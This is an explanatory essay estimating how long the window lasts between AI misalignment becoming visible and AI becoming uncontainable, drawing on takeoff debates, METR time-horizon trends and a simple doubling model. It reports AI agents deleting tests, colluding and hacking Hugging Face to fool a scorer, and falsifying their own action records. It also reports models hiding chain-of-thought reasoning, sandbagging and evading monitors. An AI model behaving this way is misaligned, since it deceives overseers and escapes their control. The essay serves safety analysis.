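# The time between visible AI misalignment and AI that cannot be contained

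## What is the warning window, and why does its length matter?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers did not intend. The risk comes from how companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour, and then learns by observation how it behaves. The leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, according to *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s. If a system at or beyond that level were misaligned, people might be unable to switch it off.

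The warning window is the time between AI reaching two levels of capability. It opens at the opening level, where a misaligned system can fail in a way that people notice and recognise. It closes at the closing level, where nobody could any longer stop or contain a misaligned system. In between, people can see the problem and still act on it.

Suppose a company asks a model to repair a faulty program that comes with tests, which are automatic checks that fail until the fault is fixed. The model cannot find the fault, so it deletes the tests. An engineer notices within the hour, restores the tests and reports the incident. Real models do this. In the 2025 online discussion of *The Problem*, one participant complained that Anthropic's Sonnet was deleting tests it could not pass.

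Now suppose a much later model has the same tendency to get its score by any method that works, and runs a research programme for months with little supervision. It can foresee that engineers would retrain it if they saw what it was doing, so it can hide the evidence and copy itself to computers the company does not control. An engineer who notices the problem this time has no simple way to correct it.

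### Years or weeks

A window of several years would let people fail, find out why and try again, as engineers usually do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, give the example of Apollo 1 in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In January 1967, a fire killed the spacecraft's crew during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven spacecraft NASA later sent to land on the Moon did so.

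If the window lasted years, AI developers could at least attempt something similar. They could look for the cause of a failure, change the training, and check whether the change still worked in the next, more capable model. Legislators could pass a law and amend it if it worked badly. Companies with no interest in remote catastrophes would also have commercial reasons to work on misalignment, because it would make their products worse. Specialists in AI risk could then leave the obvious fixes to industry and concentrate on the problems it neglected.

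A window of a few weeks rules out nearly all of this. A repair that takes six months to find comes too late, and hiring more people helps only so far, because some experiments and most legislation take time however many people work on them. Tested training methods, secure computers, and an agreement on who may halt a project and on what evidence all have to be ready before the first clear failure. Anyone who doubts that such preparations can be good enough has a reason not to build the system at all. MIRI takes that view and wants no superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it safely.

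Participants in the discussion of *The Problem* disagreed about whether the length of the window should change its conclusion. One argued that if roughly human-level AI existed for three years before vastly superhuman AI, an AI takeover would be about three times less likely. Another, defending MIRI's text, doubted that three years would change the conclusion and thought that people who plan around the window are too confident about its shape. That is a fair criticism of overconfident forecasts but a weaker reason to leave the window out of the argument. If the threefold estimate is roughly right, a three-year window would reduce the risk more than most safety measures could.

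### Christiano's test

Researchers first discussed the length of the warning window as a question about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing much of human intellectual work to far exceeding it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). But the criteria for when a takeoff had happened stayed vague, so two people could expect the same events and still disagree about how fast the takeoff would be.

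In *Takeoff speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output growing at 3% a year takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so in a slow takeoff the world would be visibly abnormal well before the most explosive growth began.

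Christiano expected AI to become more useful without a sudden jump, because people usually build a slightly worse version of a machine first, and a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would have nearly the same economic and military effect. Humans are the obvious counterexample, since chimpanzee brains are close to ours and yet chimpanzees have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies will select for it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) puts Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

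Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in a chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that a weaker precursor always exists but denied that it must arrive much earlier or have much effect when it does. In his best example, an AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators comes before one that can hide all of them, but perhaps only two hours before. The 95% system gives no warning, because it expects to be caught and therefore does nothing. Yudkowsky also expected AI to start improving AI, a process with no precedent in human history. He thought economic output would give little advance warning, since an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes most of a year. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year right up to a sudden end.

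Gross world product is a poor way to time the warning window, and the case against it does not depend on Yudkowsky's pessimism. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually while the rest of the economy held back total output. The world would then fail Christiano's test without any sudden jump in the technology. People could also lose control of AI before growth had picked up at all.

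Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, used a better definition of takeoff: the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Progress can be gradual and still be quick, and the older argument over "slow" and "fast" takeoff tended to blur the two. Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

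### The first critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky makes a further argument that is meant to hold even if progress is slow. People can learn a great deal from weak systems because they can survive mistakes with them. At some level of capability, a mistake kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it. The first attempt to align a system that capable, the "first critical try", therefore has to succeed with methods tested only on weaker systems.

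*AGI Ruin* argues that methods that worked on weak systems may fail on strong ones, partly because some problems appear late. Deliberate deception is one example, since a system has to be quite capable before it can behave well in order to mislead its developers. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear after deception does. Other problems may have no early form, because a system that cannot overpower its operators never faces a real choice about whether to do so. Researchers could try to provoke the late problems early in the laboratory, but for that to be enough, they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked outside the laboratory.

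The 2025 book calls the two regimes Before and After. Before, AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried. The point at which AI can resist changes to its goals is close to the closing level. Supplementary text to the book, reproduced in the comments on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, compares the problem to choosing a dictator. You could make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but the townspeople can still beat him up, and he knows it. The discussion of *The Problem* uses the analogy of a dragon growing up inside a city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, what people learn from the harmless infant has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down.

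Christiano accepts part of this. In a passage quoted in the same discussion, he agrees that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that earlier experiments and failures teach nothing about it. Another participant used a deliberately trivial example, that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, to argue that a change of regime proves little until somebody names the feature of the new regime that would make the old methods fail. That participant did name one he found worrying. If the AI is working against its overseers, whether they see a problem depends on whether the AI thinks it can win, so tests fail exactly where people need them. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* objects more bluntly that the dragon story assumes the discontinuity it is supposed to establish.

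Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, disputes that there is such a break in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Capabilities have grown continuously so far, and he expects failures to grow with them, so that people would see many bad outcomes before an extinction-level one. He writes in the comments that if it all ends badly, it will be because humanity "had many shots and missed them all". He adds that many copies of a model will be running, and if each considers whether to escape, some will probably try too early and get caught.

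People replying to Barak identify what is probably the weakest point in the optimistic case. His co-author on a study of scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, expects the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero in later models, which will look like progress. Companies have a strong incentive to train away the misbehaviour they can see, and that can leave the cause in place. Another commenter describes a case in which AI learns to hide its intentions reliably at one level of capability and becomes able to take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then catch and study schemers only below the first level, but their methods would have to work all the way up to the second. Between the two levels, AI could still be contained but would give no visible warning.

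The first-critical-try argument is about whether lessons from weaker systems transfer to stronger ones. It doesn't establish how long the window is, and it would apply to a window of ten years as much as to one of ten days. Length still matters indirectly, because a longer window allows more attempts and makes it more likely that the last lesson before the dangerous system comes from one nearly as capable, so transfer is more plausible.

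### From whether to how far

For a long time the main dispute was whether any warning would come at all, but by 2025 that was largely settled. *Will there be warning shots?* lists models that cheated on coding problems, pretended to share their developers' aims, and tried in laboratory settings to escape from their servers. Yudkowsky and Soares write that around 2010 people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators, but that the actual response was more or less "a collective shrug". They doubt that later signs will be much clearer. A December 2025 Lawfare review of their book listed what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book left open.

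The remaining question is how much more capable AI has to become, after the first recognisable failure, before failure is beyond repair. Barak's comments suggest a way to measure this. He notes that in cybersecurity, AI might match a top human expert of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the best nation states, and that at any steady rate of improvement there are real gaps between those stages.

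The usual yardstick is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *The most important graph in AI right now* (2025), an interview with METR's head, Beth Barnes, gives rough time horizons of 15 minutes, 30 minutes and an hour for three dates seven months apart. Growth that multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time is exponential, and the doubling time here is seven months. The first doubling added 15 minutes to the time horizon, but a later one, also taking seven months, would raise it from a week to a fortnight.

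Suppose, then, that misalignment first becomes unmistakable in systems that can do a week of expert work, and that containment fails with systems that can do a year of it. The length of the window is the number of doublings from a week to a year, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. People disagree about both factors. Yudkowsky's two-hour precursor implies that the two levels are almost the same, so even slow progress would cross the gap at once. Barak thinks they are far apart and that progress will stay near its measured trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak in the same comments that progress will be fairly continuous. But he expects it to be so fast that an AI able to seize its developer's data centre and get away with it will exist before any AI has seized one and been caught and shut down.

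## How does the simplest model turn capability growth into months?

The simplest model has three inputs. A is the opening level and B is the closing level, both given as time horizons in hours of expert work, and T is the doubling time in months. If T never changes, then t months after the window opens the time horizon is

A × 2^(t/T)

because it doubles once for every T months that pass. The window closes when this quantity reaches B. If that takes W months, then A × 2^(W/T) = B, and dividing both sides by A leaves 2^(W/T) = B/A. The exponent W/T is the number of times A must double to become B. Call that number N. A logarithm to base 2 answers exactly this question (how many doublings make this ratio?), so

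N = log₂(B/A)

W = N × T

In the running example, A is 40 hours, a working week, and B is 2,000 hours, a working year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, counts a working month as 167 hours, which makes a year about 2,000. Five doublings take the time horizon from 40 hours to 1,280, and a sixth would take it to 2,560. It reaches 2,000 a little under two thirds of the way through the sixth doubling, so N is about 5.6. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the window lasts about 20 months.

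Both levels are illustrative. No experiment has shown that misalignment becomes unmistakable at a week or that containment fails at a year, and readers can use other levels in the same formula.

A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, and an AI that succeeds at the task usually finishes several times faster. The parts of a 2,000-hour task must also depend on one another. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could split them up. A long effort to debug a complex system is closer to the intended meaning, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

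METR's forecasts use the same arithmetic. In early 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A working month is 200 times as long, or 7.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in about four and a half years, in the second half of 2029. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031.

### Why the ratio matters

Under steady doubling, going from 40 hours to 80 takes as long as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step adds 25 times as many hours. The length of the window depends on the ratio between its starting and ending levels, so the difference between them is a poor guide to it. A window from 40 minutes to 2,000 minutes would last as long as the running example, which goes from 40 hours to 2,000 hours. A window from one hour to 1,961 hours spans the same difference as the running example but takes nearly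 11 doublings, almost twice as many.

The same property makes the end of the window easy to misjudge. Halfway through the 20 months, AI can do tasks of about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. It can do half-year tasks only 3.6 months before the window closes. Someone who measured progress by task length in hours would think, at the halfway point, that most of the progress was still to come.

Using a ratio also removes one kind of measurement error. Suppose every published time horizon is twice as long as it should be. AI then reaches true one-week and one-year horizons one doubling later than the chart suggests, so the window starts later but keeps its length. This helps because the horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic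 error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would change a 20-month window by less than two months. The reanalysis did not test for one possible bias. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time itself.

An error at only one end does not cancel, but the logarithm reduces its effect. Setting B too low by a factor of 2.3 shortens the estimated window by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at T = 3.6. An error in T changes W by the same proportion. Halving the doubling time shortens the window as much as lowering the closing level from a year's work to seven weeks' work.

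Yudkowsky's two-hour precursor is the extreme case. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 0.05% in two hours.

### Time to notice and time to correct

Not all of the window is available for prevention. People first have to notice the failure and then correct its cause, and AI keeps improving while they do. Let d be the months needed to notice and r the months needed to correct. If the correction starts only once somebody has noticed, the usable window is

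U = W − d − r

In the running example, the time to notice a failure (d) is 3 months and the time to correct it (r) is 12. Three months to notice is plausible even for a dramatic failure. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents at OpenAI began breaking out onto the internet in May 2026. OpenAI disclosed this at the end of July, and the public learned how serious it was in August. The 12 months for correction is a round figure, and there is so little evidence on repair times that much shorter or much longer values are also defensible.

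The table applies these values to four doubling times. Seven months is the trend since 2019, which METR (2026) still found after adding longer tasks to its tests. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the 3.6-month figure. Of the other two doubling times, one is shorter than 3.6 months and one is longer.

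| Doubling time (months) | Growth in a year | Window W (months) | Usable window U (months) | Time horizon when the correction is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 52-fold | 12 | −3 | 5,700 hours |
| 3.6 | 10-fold | 20 | 5 | 720 hours |
| 4.9 | 5.5-fold | 28 | 13 | 330 hours |
| 7.0 | 3.3-fold | 40 | 25 | 180 hours |

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, people finish the correction with five months to spare. That is enough time to check whether it works, but not to make a second attempt, which would take another 15 months. Of the doubling times in the table, only seven months leaves room for two complete rounds of noticing and correcting. At 2.1 months, people finish the correction three months after capability reaches the closing level.

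The last column matters for whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. At T = 3.6, if engineers start correcting a failure in a system with a one-week time horizon, the best systems can handle tasks of more than four months by the time the engineers finish. The correction has to work on a system whose time horizon is 18 times as long as that of the one that failed. At T = 7, it is between four and five times as long. Each figure in the column is also the lowest closing level at which the correction would still arrive in time, given that doubling time.

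Setting U to zero gives the break-even doubling time, at which the correction is ready just as the window closes:

T = (d + r) / N

In the running example this is 15 divided by 5.6, or about 2.7 months. Progress would reach that pace if it ran about 35% faster than the 3.6-month pace. The same calculation also gives the time available for the correction. If people take three months to notice the problem, they have up to 17 months to correct it at T = 3.6 but less than nine at T = 2.1.

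*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a closely related comparison, called "control lag", between how often AI systems change in consequential ways and how long it takes to assess those changes and respond adequately. The paper adds that a lag does not by itself mean that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Similarly, a negative U means that the correction will come too late if nobody slows down and nothing else contains the system in the meantime.

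### What the model assumes

The arithmetic is reliable. The assumptions behind it are much less so, and there are five of them.

The model puts all of capability on one scale. If that is wrong, AI could reach the closing level in one dangerous skill, such as hacking, while its general score still implied that months remained. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and each factor of ten is worth 3.3 doublings, or a year at T = 3.6. Even within software, equal ratios of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.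 Outside that region, difficulty rose roughly in step with the logarithm of human time, as the model requires. This gives some support for using the model on a window that starts at 40 hours, but METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so the whole running example lies beyond the well-measured range. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no available measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius are.

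In this model, levels A and B stay fixed. If they move, the formula gives the wrong length for the window. Stronger defences would raise the closing level and lengthen the window, while giving AI wider access to important systems would lower it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same AI model can be manageable with restricted permissions and hard to control once it is connected to critical infrastructure. They also doubt that a single threshold is always appropriate, since control may weaken gradually and differently across domains.

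The model assumes that growth is smooth, with a constant doubling time. If progress accelerates, the last doublings before the closing level will be the shortest, so people will have the least time when the systems are most dangerous. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The window falls from 20 months to 16, and the usable window from five months to one. METR found that steady doubling fitted models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that other growth curves are also compatible with the measurements. It estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is steady, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. There are also reasons outside the data to expect acceleration. Lifland,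 Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR has estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. The 3.6-month figure may already reflect part of this acceleration.

Companies release one model at a time, so even a steady trend advances in jumps. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from past doublings gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median forecast to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded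 that her forecasts already looked much too conservative. METR's estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is weak evidence about the pace of progress. But the episode shows that forecasters can put little trust in the simple model over a few months, which is the length of the usable window at T = 3.6.

The simplest model assumes that there is one leading system and that everybody knows how capable it is. If a more capable system exists out of sight, the window opened earlier than people think. METR publishes time horizons only for public models and cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. An unreleased model one doubling ahead of the public frontier shortens the window by 3.6 months, which leaves less than two of the five usable months. If several companies are near the frontier, a correction made by one of them doesn't protect anyone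 from a competitor that hasn't adopted it.

Finally, the model assumes that misalignment shows itself as soon as a system can fail visibly. If a misaligned system behaves well while it expects to be caught, the first recognisable failure comes late or never, and any delay shortens the usable window by the same amount. Sienicki and Sienicki separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and a time horizon measures only the first. Suppose the tendency is present at a one-week horizon but stays hidden until the horizon reaches four weeks. Those two doublings take about seven months at T = 3.6, which turns a usable window of five months into a shortfall of about two months.

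## What capability levels open and close the window?

The running example's two levels, a week and a year of expert work, are placeholders. To replace them with measurements, people would have to agree on what counts as a recognisable failure and what counts as losing containment. Researchers use several definitions of each, and the choice can change the window's length by more than a year.

### What counts as a recognisable failure

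The lowest threshold is misbehaviour in a laboratory test, where researchers give a model a chance to gain something by cheating, lying or resisting shutdown and watch what it does. AI reached this threshold before 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and drifting away from aligned behaviour over time. The institute found evidence of all seven in experiments and in products already in use.

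Laboratory evidence can mislead in both directions. A sceptic can say that researchers provoked the misbehaviour with a contrived scenario. A clean result may also mean little, because models increasingly recognise tests, and O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that some then act more safely or less capably. Unplanned cases are the most convincing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It set off a security alert but did no damage.

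A stricter definition requires that somebody catch the misbehaviour in real use. The coding models that deleted tests in 2025 met it. This definition depends on monitoring, since a company that checks few of its models' actions will find few incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology grades the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the indicators appear only in research, Level 2 adds isolated incidents in use, and Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses.

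The highest bar is harm that outsiders recognise as misalignment. They have to see that an AI caused the damage and that nobody had asked it to, because an attack that an AI carries out on a criminal's orders is evidence of misuse. Even then, people may draw the wrong lesson. The obvious response to an AI-run cyberattack is to buy better AI for defence, which doesn't change how developers train their models. The institute's Level 4 comes closest to this bar. It covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

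Models with time horizons of about an hour met the laboratory definition in 2025. If the window opened at that level instead of when AI can do a week's work, it would last 39 months instead of 20, assuming time horizons double every 3.6 months. The extra 19 months all come before AI can do a week's work, so the looser definition doesn't give anyone more time after that point.

### The incident of July 2026

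In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The two break-ins are better treated as one incident, because the agents came from the same round of cybersecurity evaluations and the first break-in led directly into the second. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both as one incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July and leaves out what happened to OpenAI's infrastructure afterwards. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that, according to OpenAI, two other incidents, involving UK AISI and the security company Irregular, were separate.

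OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were running a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They were trying to pass the evaluation, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

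OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. During a training run on 12 May, an agent left the first message for other agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but its findings did not reach the leaders who later handled the security response. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the damaged service, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI had not yet realised that the agents were its own. It began investigating after a security alert on 19 July, identified the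 agents as its own the next day, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The time to notice depends on who has to notice. The internal team took about two weeks from the first message, OpenAI as a company took ten, and the public waited fifteen for the full reports of 26 August. The running example allows three months, which leaves a usable window of five months at a 3.6-month doubling time. Allowing two weeks instead would raise the window to almost eight months, and allowing fifteen weeks would cut it to a little under five. Most of the delay at OpenAI came after somebody had seen the behaviour, so better internal reporting might have saved more time than better detection.

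The incident easily meets the laboratory definition. It is less clear whether it counts as real use, since no customer was using the agents. But it makes more sense to classify an incident by where its consequences fall than by where the run began, and these agents entered a real company's systems and obtained some private data. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold in the setup it uses for ChatGPT. A low incident rate in a product can therefore reflect the safeguards around a model more than the model's own tendencies.

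Outsiders could tell that an AI had carried out the attack before they could tell that it was misaligned. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent was responsible, but the agent might have been following a criminal's instructions. Only OpenAI could establish that no person had directed it. Given that, the incident had most of the features of the institute's Level 4: measurable harm, some concealment, and at least three indicators. The agents took unauthorised access, coordinated in ways that got round human control, and competently pursued a goal their developers had not intended. However, the incident wasn't widespread and the harm was modest. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

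July 2026 is therefore a reasonable date for when the window opened under the most demanding of the three definitions, though outsiders depended on the developer to tell them what they were looking at. Converting that date into a time horizon is harder. The estimate of a week is still a guess, because it is beyond what METR could reliably measure.

### What counts as losing containment

OpenAI could still end the July incident by stopping the evaluation runs and quarantining the research model. At Level 5 of the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures like these are ineffective, and few options for containment remain. This describes the closing level well but is a poor way to forecast it, because people would confirm they had reached it by failing to regain control. A forecast needs to be based on an AI ability that researchers can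 test beforehand.

One candidate is the ability to survive and replicate outside the developer's control. Evaluators would have to measure whether a model can obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find or pay for computers to run them on, and keep running while people try to shut it down. RepliBench, a set of tests that UK AISI published in 2025, covers parts of this process in simulated settings. Persistence is the hardest part to test because how long a single copy lasts, which might be only an afternoon on a rented server, depends on the people searching for it as well as on the AI.

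Some of the necessary skills have arrived quickly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it under tighter monitoring, and the rating does not imply that Astra could escape or would try. But an escape would probably require this ability, and a released model had it less than two months after the July incident. If the remaining skills arrive soon, the gap between the opening and closing levels is smaller than the gap between a week and a year.

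A second candidate is AI that can automate AI research. It could speed up progress enough to bring the other candidates within reach before people had finished responding to the first failure, though research alone would not defeat containment. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, uses this threat model. One of its tests for the highest level is whether AI delivers a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Evaluators would have to measure the pace of a whole research programme, which is much harder than scoring a set of tasks, and they would get a result only after the acceleration had begun.

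Forecasters often use a higher level, AI that outmatches top experts at nearly all cognitive work. Measuring it would take comparisons in hundreds of fields, including many where experts disagree about what good work looks like. This level is probably too high to mark when the window closes, so it is more useful as an upper limit. To escape containment, an AI has to outmatch the people and systems guarding it, and it could do that while still being mediocre in unrelated fields such as history.

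The broadest candidate for the window's close is the point of no return, when people can no longer change the outcome, whether or not any AI has resisted them. Testing a model cannot locate this point, because it depends on how much institutions rely on AI and whether anybody has the authority and the will to stop. A government that ran its hospitals and power grid on AI it could not replace might pass this point while the off switch still worked. Another candidate is the point at which an AI can keep surviving while people try to shut it down. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "cannot be contained", and evaluators can at least test parts of this ability.

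Nobody knows which time horizons these definitions correspond to. The table gives the length of the window in months for a range of guesses, assuming that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Opening level | Closing level of ten weeks (400 hours) | Closing level of one year (2,000 hours) | Closing level of ten years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 31 | 39 | 51 |
| One week (40 hours) | 12 | 20 | 32 |
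| Four weeks (160 hours) | 5 | 13 | 25 |

A window that opened when AI could do week-long tasks would last 12 months if AI could survive outside its developer's control once it could do ten-week tasks. In the running example, noticing and correcting a failure takes 15 months, so the correction would come three months too late. If containment held until AI could do tasks that take an expert ten years, the same response would be complete 17 months before the window closed.

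### When the closing level comes first

Every window in the table is positive because each opening level is lower than the closing level, but that order isn't guaranteed. Suppose that no failure becomes visible until AI can do 4,000-hour tasks, while containment fails at 2,000 hours. The number of doublings is then log₂(2,000/4,000) = −1, and the window is −3.6 months, so people see the first sign 3.6 months after they have lost the ability to act on it. If the first visible failure is also the first that nobody can contain, the window is zero. A zero or negative window is worse than the negative usable window that comes from slow repairs, because in that case people at least know about the problem and can decide to slow down while they work on it.

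To produce this result, a misaligned system would need aims that extend beyond its current task, so that it benefits from waiting. It would also have to understand that its developers would retrain it or shut it down if they saw those aims, and it would have to hide its reasoning from them. A long time horizon does not guarantee any of these conditions, so the first visible failure depends on the system's aims and how readable its reasoning is, as well as on what it can do.

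The July agents had little reason to wait, because they were trying to pass the tasks in front of them and gained nothing by behaving well and failing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. But the falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary published under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident shows that this short-sighted kind of misalignment is visible at mid-2026 levels of capability, but it is much weaker evidence of when people would notice a patient kind.

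The agents' reasoning was also easy to read. Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and some of the July agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. OpenAI had software that monitors such reasoning but was not running it on these evaluations. When OpenAI later tested its current monitor on the records, it concluded that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

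That advantage is shrinking. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on AISI's own pre-release testing, that several of the properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

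Good results become harder to interpret as models become less readable. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's new alignment training may well explain these results. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, so it does not show that Astra hides anything unprompted. Still, a model that had become better at concealment would also produce fewer flags.

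### How much can a model think without writing?

One way to measure hidden reasoning is by the time horizon of tasks that a model does without writing any reasoning down. If that horizon is short, a long and complicated plan should leave traces in the text. *Think Fast*, a 2026 study, estimated a horizon of 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with uncertainty ranging from under a minute to about an hour, as reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) found 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems alone, with a doubling time of nine months.

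Astra appears to be well above that trend. Doubling every nine months from Greenblatt's figure would give about seven minutes by September 2026, while the newer estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The newer estimate is rough. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every one. Without that assumption, the best-fitting horizon on the short-answer tasks rises from 19 minutes to two and a half hours. One commenter thought the assumption unreasonable and would say only that the horizon, if Astra has one, is above 8 minutes. The results also range from 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours on a monitoring exercise.

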